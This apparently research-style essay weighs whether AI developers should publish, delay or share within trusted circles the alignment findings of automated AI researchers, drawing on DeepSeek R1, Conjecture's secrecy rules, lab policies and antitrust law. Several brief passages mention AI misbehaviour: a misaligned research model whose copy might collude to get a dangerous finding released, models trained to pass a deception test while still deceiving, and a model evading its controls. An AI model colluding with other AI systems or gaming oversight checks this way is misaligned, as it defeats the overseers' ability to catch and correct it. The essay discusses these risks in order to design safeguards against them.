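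DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, about 4.3 months later, and explained how it had trained the model. It first made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to the base version of its V3 model, without giving it any worked examples to imitate. R1-Zero matched OpenAI's o1 series in mathematics and programming, according to the review *DeepSeek* (2025). For R1 itself, DeepSeek alternated between training on examples and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a tenth as much computing to train R1 as OpenAI had used for o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

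It is unclear how much OpenAI's announcement helped DeepSeek. DeepSeek had published GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm it used, several months before o1 appeared, so it may already have been heading in the same direction. Or the announcement may have persuaded it to put far more effort into an approach it would otherwise have explored slowly. Either way, keeping the recipe private protected OpenAI from DeepSeek for only a few months.

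Other laboratories may have been faster. Epoch AI reports a rumor that Anthropic had a working version within about two weeks of o1's announcement. It also notes that OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it. The secret may therefore have lasted considerably longer than the gap between the two releases, and most of that time may have passed before outsiders knew there was anything to copy.

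Reproducing the method didn't make DeepSeek's product as good as OpenAI's. R1 did not fully catch up on WeirdML, which tests models on unfamiliar machine-learning problems. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, unlike Kimi K3 and another recent Chinese model, GLM-5.3. That is surely an exaggeration, but the gap between open and closed models did start growing again after R1. Interconnects, a newsletter by the researcher Nathan Lambert, describes open models as permanently catching up, because closed ones keep learning to do more valuable work. On this evidence, a leader's advantage comes more from continuing to produce improvements than from protecting any single one.

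The case also gives some support to deciding separately for each finding whether to publish it. OpenAI kept its method for building reasoning models private but published deliberative alignment, a way of using reasoning for safety. DeepSeek then worked out its own method for building them. Less than three months after the release of DeepSeek's R1, the STAR-1 team was using the model to make training data for deliberative alignment. Withholding the capability method only delayed its spread, and because the safety method was public, researchers could apply it once they had reasoning models.

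### Which secrets are worth keeping

A training method that visibly improves a product is hard to keep secret for long. Its owner has to release the product to profit from it, and competitors can then see that the method works. Because rivals will soon have such methods anyway, there is little reason to withhold them. Publishing them also does little to make rivals safer, unless the paper describes a safety use they would have missed.

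Some of an automated alignment researcher's findings could stay secret longer than the methods behind OpenAI's o1 did. The system works inside the laboratory, so its owner doesn't have to release anything that reveals what it has found. If it discovers a general explanation of how models reason, competitors won't see a better chatbot and start looking for the cause. The case for secrecy is strongest for this kind of finding, particularly if a rival would need little extra computing to exploit it. The secret would end sooner if staff left for other companies, or if rivals ran similar systems on the same published research, which supplied most of the techniques in Anthropic's August study. Even a month of secrecy could be worthwhile if the leader uses it for safety work, since on the earlier assumptions its automated researcher could do more than a year of sequential work in a month.

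A finding that improves only safety, such as a better output classifier, could stay secret for years because a rival with no commercial reason to want it may never look for it. Withholding it would gain the leader almost nothing, since it would do little to help a competitor build a stronger model. But publishing it may not achieve much either, because the rival could accept every result and still decline to pay for the extra computing. To change that decision, someone would have to make the classifier cheaper to run or require companies to use one.

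## How developers decide what to publish

Some of an automated researcher's findings would reach rivals within months even if the developer withheld them, while others might stay secret for years, so the developer can't sensibly apply one rule to them all. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed differential publishing, which means choosing how widely to release each finding by weighing its use for alignment against its use for capabilities.

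### Choosing an audience

Hobbhahn and Chan expect foundational insights to be the riskiest findings, because they can lead to major changes in how engineers design or train models. Methods that detect something in a finished model, such as probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity), usually carry less risk. A paper that adds another example of a known mechanism carries very little risk.

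After rating a finding for both uses, the researcher chooses who should see it. The narrowest choice is to send a private document to a few trusted people. A post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum is public, but its readers are more likely to care about alignment than those of any other public venue. A preprint reaches academics, and a paper at a major conference reaches a wider and more mixed readership. Publicity can bring a finding more readers than its venue normally would. After a Twitter thread about Nanda's research on how networks learn went viral, his work circulated widely among academics who study interpretability.

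Hobbhahn and Chan advise caution in doubtful cases, because a researcher can show a finding to more people later but can't take it back. They also think a narrow release keeps most of the direct benefit to alignment, which comes from a fairly small community working on similar problems, while a wider release mainly attracts newcomers to the field and helps researchers' careers. This argument was reasonable for interpretability in 2023, when developers could use few of its findings in their products. It applies less well to an automated researcher, because the owner may want rivals to adopt the system's methods, and a narrow release would miss the rivals' engineers.

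The procedure also has no threshold, so two people can agree that a finding is very useful for both purposes and still choose different audiences. Anyone who could estimate the four numbers could decide by comparing p × s with q × c. Hobbhahn and Chan suggest that researchers who are unsure ask someone more senior.

### Conjecture's levels of secrecy

Conjecture, an AI safety company, wrote detailed rules for its staff and published them so that outsiders could hold the company to them. The rules apply only to information that could speed up progress toward AGI, so an employee can't use them to hide something embarrassing. They cover code and new methods, and they also bar staff from revealing that Conjecture has used a published technique to train networks faster, or is even interested in doing so, because this would draw attention to the technique.

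Conjecture shares secret information only with people on a written list. It shares private information with particular groups, such as everyone at Conjecture or at another alignment organization, but prefers to avoid this level because it is often unclear who belongs to a group. Anyone may have public information, which Conjecture assumes it can never withdraw.

At Conjecture, a project's leader chooses its secrecy level at the start, together with a coordinator who has access to every restricted project. The company made its chief executive, Connor Leahy, the coordinator and named three colleagues who would replace him in turn. Any technical project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as secret. Anyone may ask for secrecy, and Leahy has to justify a refusal. Each restricted project has a document that lists who knows about it and which details they may discuss more freely.

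| Change | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Secret to private | Every project member and the coordinator |
| Private to public | Every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Private or public to secret | The coordinator and, in most cases, the project leader |
| Adding someone to a secret project | The members, with a final decision or veto for the coordinator |

When it published the policy, Conjecture was still recruiting the trusted outsiders. It was considering Christiano and Hubinger, among others.

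Conjecture based its strict secrecy rules on the chance that someone in a group will leak. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, there is only a 21% chance that all of them will. At 99% each, the chance is 74%. Conjecture therefore keeps its access lists short, asks staff to discuss restricted work aloud rather than in writing, and dismisses anyone who deliberately leaks it, including senior leaders. These rules are meant to prevent careless leaks, and other policies are meant to protect against spies.

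Some of this would be easier with AI agents. A developer can control which files an agent sees, and an agent won't leave to work for another company. But agents write everything down, so anyone who obtains their logs has the whole project. Separating the agents may also slow their research, although the only evidence for this is a single Anthropic run in which the agents had no shared forum or leaderboard.

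Conjecture's rules let any one project member block publication indefinitely. This makes sense if a leak could be catastrophic and the finding has little immediate use elsewhere, but it is a poor rule for a method that another company could soon use to make its model safer.

### What the large developers say and do

OpenAI said in its 2018 Charter that it was publishing most of its AI research. It expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it published, but also to make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. The Charter, still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, doesn't explain what to do with safety research that also raises capabilities, which is the hardest case for an automated alignment researcher.

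Altman (2026) doesn't mention publishing research in *Our principles*, OpenAI's newer statement of principles. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious alignment problems before continuing. He also promises that OpenAI will explain when, how and why its operating principles change. OpenAI has therefore neither repeated nor openly withdrawn the Charter's statements about publication.

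OpenAI was once nervous about releasing the weights of its early model GPT-2, a worry Altman now calls misplaced. A developer that holds back a model unnecessarily can release it later, as OpenAI did, but it can't take back something dangerous it has already published.

*On closed-door AI safety research* reports differing accounts of OpenAI's practice from former employees. A policy researcher said approval to publish had become harder to get over several years, especially for a paper that described a problem without a solution. A former member of the technical staff said the Superalignment team had mostly been free to publish, and that breakthroughs tended to "diffuse around informally" in any case.

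In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic says it generally doesn't publish capabilities research, such as work on more efficient training or better reinforcement-learning algorithms, because it doesn't want to speed up capabilities progress. It states no such restriction for two kinds of safety research: alignment capabilities research, which develops methods for making models helpful, honest and harmless, and alignment science, which investigates whether those methods work.

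The categories "alignment capabilities" and "alignment science" are a poor guide to capability spillover. Anthropic counts RLHF as alignment capabilities research and acknowledges that such methods are often economically valuable. It counts research on generalization as alignment science, but a good theory of generalization might help a rival more than a slightly faster training algorithm would. A company that decided by category alone would publish the theory and withhold the algorithm.

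Anthropic's researchers seem to decide case by case. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports that in late 2023 a prominent member of the company's technical staff said it published safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it didn't publish everything. The author understood that the company weighed the benefits of each release against dual-use risks and commercial costs, and leaned toward publishing. Another lead researcher later gave much the same account, adding that teams also consider whether a paper is worth the effort. Both accounts come from employees, but they are consistent with Anthropic's release of the code and setup from its experiments with automated researchers.

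Anthropic has become less reluctant to show what its models can do. In a 2023 document, it explained that it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The document was still on Anthropic's website in July 2026, along with an announcement of Claude Opus 5, which the company called a step-change improvement. Its stated policy on publishing capability methods is the same, but rivals can see what is possible from every leading model it releases.

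Google DeepMind has reportedly gone further in delaying papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times described stricter vetting there, based on interviews with seven current and former scientists (cited in *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, The Next Web, 2025). Researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish, and some "strategic" papers on generative AI faced a six-month embargo. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research elsewhere. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) described the same policy in August 2026 and mentioned no later change.

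DeepMind's reported six-month embargo is longer than DeepSeek took to follow OpenAI's o1 with R1, so it could outlast most of a paper's competitive value. Rivals would also have to wait for any safety method in the paper that they wouldn't think of themselves. The embargo reportedly applied to strategic papers, not safety research in particular, and DeepMind has published a long account of its approach to AGI safety.

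Restrictions may also push researchers out. Zeki Data, a firm that tracks hiring, found that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one it lost in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki linked part of the decline to the tighter publication rules. Of those who left in the final year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, presumably taking what they knew with them. If the embargo contributed to those departures, it helped spread the knowledge it was supposed to protect. But current and former staff also mentioned low morale, rivals' cash offers and stock in companies about to go public, so the rules may have had little effect.

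Outsiders often can't tell why a company withholds a paper. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, former DeepMind researchers said the company held back work that made its own models look weak or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Hiding its own poor results has an obvious commercial benefit. It may have withheld the work on OpenAI's models to keep attackers from exploiting the weaknesses, or to avoid a public fight with a competitor. Anthropic's unpublished capabilities research presents the same difficulty.

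### Partial sharing and competition law

Developers also share some safety information with each other without publishing it. In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement, drafted by the Frontier Model Forum, to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities, including a model's ability to act autonomously. But *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that the agreement doesn't appear to cover remedies, such as alignment techniques, and that its public description doesn't make clear how binding it is. A member might therefore warn the others that its model had evaded its controls, but not tell them how it fixed the problem.

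In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, using only ones that were already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests they may have feared that sharing unreleased models would attract regulators' attention. A developer can learn from such tests how its model fails, while the tester reveals little about how it builds its own. But tests of public models come too late to prevent the release of one with a serious fault.

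The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some of these agreements, such as price fixing, and judge most others by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Felstead explains that another law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to weigh joint research this way, including the exchange of findings. It also limits the damages companies may have to pay. It doesn't protect agreements to restrict output, which could include a joint pause in development.

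In its Charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Felstead thinks a court might treat this kind of arrangement as an illegal agreement to restrict output, depending on its details.

Companies also lack official guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. The agencies invited comments on a replacement from February to May 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*. Officials at both agencies have since doubted that AI companies need a special exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging".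 The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern.

The current dispute is mostly about slowing development. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) explains that the waiver Amodei requested in September 2026 would let companies discuss joint limits on the pace of development. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request a ruse. Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI. The consumers built their complaint from the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

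Exchanging alignment findings looks legally much safer than agreeing on a pace. Mondaq's article suggests the agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity as a model because it allowed companies to share technical information about threats while keeping prices, output and strategic plans to themselves. A warning about a new kind of deception would fit that model well.

A trusted circle is harder to defend under competition law if its members share findings that also improve their products. Suppose three of the largest developers exchange a method that halves the cost of training and promise to keep it from smaller competitors. All three profit from this agreement to exclude others. *The “Safety” Cartel* makes a related objection, that the companies cooperate on safety in the same areas in which they compete. A developer avoids this problem if it publishes the method or decides on its own to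 keep it private. Competition law therefore seems to discourage trusted circles most for dual-use findings, the ones that supporters most want them to handle.

Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, although Felstead considers this more onerous than relying on new guidelines. Requesting a review for each finding would make little sense if rivals might make the same finding within a few months. Developers could instead submit the circle's rules once, including who may join and what members may exchange.

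### Decisions on three findings

If an automated researcher produces a test for deception, a data-efficient training recipe and a theory that predicts how models generalize, it makes sense for the developer to release each one differently.

The deception test is a probe that warns when a model's internal activity suggests that it is misleading someone. The developer should publish all of it except some of the test cases. A rival could use the probe for little besides detecting deception, because it doesn't change how a model is designed or trained. The rival also needs the method itself, because nobody else can examine its model's internal activity without its cooperation.

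The main risk is that rivals will misuse the test. Hobbhahn and Chan warn that developers might train models against a published test for deception until the models pass it but still deceive people in ways the test misses. They recommend withholding some evaluations. For example, the developer could write 1,000 test scenarios, publish 700 chosen at random and give the other 300 to independent evaluators. If a rival's model later failed 5% of the public scenarios but 20% of the withheld ones, the gap would be much too large to be due to chance. It would suggest that the rival had trained on the public scenarios and that the developer should have published fewer.

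If a training recipe lets a developer align a model with a few thousand examples instead of hundreds of thousands, rivals would adopt it to save money. Its method of choosing examples might work equally well for training models to program. The developer should delay publishing the recipe, because publication does much less harm once rivals are about to discover it anyway.

A three-month delay would be reasonable, with a rule that it ends early if another developer announces something similar. By the time the delay ends, a rival may know how to save money with the recipe but not have considered its use for safety, so the developer should publish its safety data and tests along with the method. It could also release the finished dataset immediately and withhold only the method for choosing examples, but a rival might work out from the dataset why so few examples were enough.

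If a developer delays publishing an alignment recipe and a rival meanwhile releases a harmful model because it thought alignment would cost too much, the developer waited too long. If rivals report large savings on unrelated training soon after publication, the developer probably published the recipe too early.

A theory of generalization would predict from a model's training how it will behave in unfamiliar situations. A developer could use it to predict whether a model that is honest on questions people can check will stay honest on questions they can't, and an engineer could use it to find which of a hundred designs will learn best without paying to train them all. The theory would be a fundamental insight into transformers, and Hobbhahn and Chan expect such an insight to improve capabilities more than a narrower technique for separating the concepts that overlap inside a network.

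The developer should keep the theory within a trusted circle at first, because it may be one of the few findings that account for most of the impact. The circle should include people at other organizations who will look for mistakes in the theory as well as ways to use it. It also has to be small, because if ten people each have a 95% chance of keeping the secret, the chance that all of them do is about 60%.

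Members could publish the theory's predictions about particular models before anyone tests those predictions. Outsiders would then learn how often the theory is right without learning how it works. Other developers could ask for predictions about their own models, although they might have to reveal details of how those models were trained.

Sharing the theory only within the circle was a mistake if, after a year, members have used it to improve products but not to make any model safer. It was also a mistake if an outside group publishes the same theory within weeks, because the developer would then have missed useful criticism for the sake of a very short delay.

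In the discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's post, one participant asked whether people would publish a tool that could explain every part of a network. A strong supporter of open publication was unsure, because their main reason for publishing interpretability research was to speed up more of it, and such a tool would leave little to do. The supporter considered only the benefit to research. Other developers would still need the tool, or a complete theory of generalization, to make their own models safe.

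### Reading 1,601 methods

Automated researchers can produce findings faster than people can review them. At 15 minutes each, one person would need about 400 hours, or ten working weeks, to read the 1,601 methods from Anthropic's August study. No team of agents worked for more than 48 hours. If all the teams had worked at the same time, Anthropic would have needed 25 reviewers working two eight-hour days to keep up. Fifteen minutes is also barely enough to understand a new training method, and working out what a rival might do with it would take longer.

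The developer could read only the ten winning methods, which would take two and a half hours, and keep the others private. But the agents' leaderboard ranked methods by how well they fixed an alignment failure, so a method that greatly improved math but did nothing for sycophancy would finish near the bottom and go unread. Keeping it private would stop rivals from learning about it, though the developer's own engineers might still find it in the records. Outside researchers might also repeat failed attempts that the developer had kept private.

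An AI system could do the first reading. The model that checked the agents' code for broken rules could look for capability uses at the same time. Suppose that one method in a thousand contains a major capability insight, and that the screening model catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the other methods. It would flag about 80 of the 1,601 methods, which people could then review in about 160 hours at two hours each. There would be a 15% chance that the model had missed at least one major insight, and an 80% chance after ten batches of the same size.

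To measure how many insights the model catches, the developer could mix in findings with known capability uses, provided they weren't in the model's training data. If it caught 45 out of 50, its true rate would probably be between 78% and 97%. But the test covers only uses that people have already recognized. A participant in the 2023 discussion doubted that researchers could tell in advance which insights would help alignment more than capabilities, and thought they would often find out years after publication, when the field had worked out everything an insight could do.

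Another participant thought researchers should withhold work only when they have a specific reason to expect harm, since almost any basic research could conceivably help someone. That rule would be useful for a screening model, which would have to name a capability use for each method it flagged. An agent could then try that use on a small model. At the $22 an hour that Wen and colleagues paid for their agents, testing 80 methods for four hours each would cost about $7,000. A successful trial would give reviewers a definite result to assess, though a failed one wouldn't prove that the method was harmless at a larger scale.

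The screening model should not be a copy of the model that did the research. A copy might overlook the same uses of a finding, and if the research model were misaligned, a copy might help it get a dangerous finding released. Successful screening also gathers the developer's most commercially useful alignment findings into a single list. Unless the developer keeps its capabilities engineers from seeing that list, a procedure meant to limit spillover to rivals will speed up work on the developer's own next model.

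### Who should decide

A developer that can profit from withheld findings has a conflict of interest in deciding what to withhold. Conjecture's policy wouldn't remove the conflict, because it requires outsiders to approve publication but not secrecy. That suits a company that mainly fears leaks. When a developer gains commercially from withholding safety research, outsiders should also have to approve keeping a finding private for more than a short time.

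The developer's safety researchers can't be the only check on what it publishes. Participants in a 2023 discussion disagreed about how much freedom Anthropic's interpretability team had. One thought the researchers probably had almost complete autonomy in choosing projects. Another expected them to feel pressure even without orders, because they would want to impress colleagues who were most excited by capability improvements. If the second participant was right, sincere researchers could still overestimate the danger of sharing a finding that their employer values.

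*On closed-door AI safety research* proposes that independent auditors see all of a laboratory's safety research under a confidentiality agreement. The auditors could then certify that the laboratory shares enough of it, and the laboratory wouldn't have to publish everything. The post also considers a law requiring publication under certain conditions. A regulator would have trouble demanding findings it didn't know existed, and the post warns that such a law may be too hard to enforce.

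Outside evaluators may soon have some of the access needed to review decisions about what to publish. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators inside frontier companies and give them employee-like access to internal systems, training processes and safety practices. He gives METR, an organization that tests AI models, as an example. Altman said OpenAI would bring in evaluators as well, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Amodei wants the evaluators to monitor safety and hasn't proposed that they review publication decisions, but they could see withheld findings and the company's recorded reasons for withholding them.

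A company is unlikely to admit evaluators who can publish its trade secrets over its objections. Under a more realistic arrangement, every decision to withhold a safety finding would expire, perhaps after three months, unless the evaluators agreed to extend it. If the company still kept the finding private, the evaluators could report their disagreement without describing the finding. Their contract would need to prevent the company from dismissing them for reporting it.

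The evaluators could also publish how many findings the company was withholding, and how many of those it had attributed to capability risk, misuse or lack of time. Conjecture would object even to this, since it wanted as few people as possible to know how many secret projects it had. But these numbers would help a rival very little, whereas a description such as "a theory that predicts generalization" would reveal that such a theory exists, and the rival could then set its own automated researcher to look for it.
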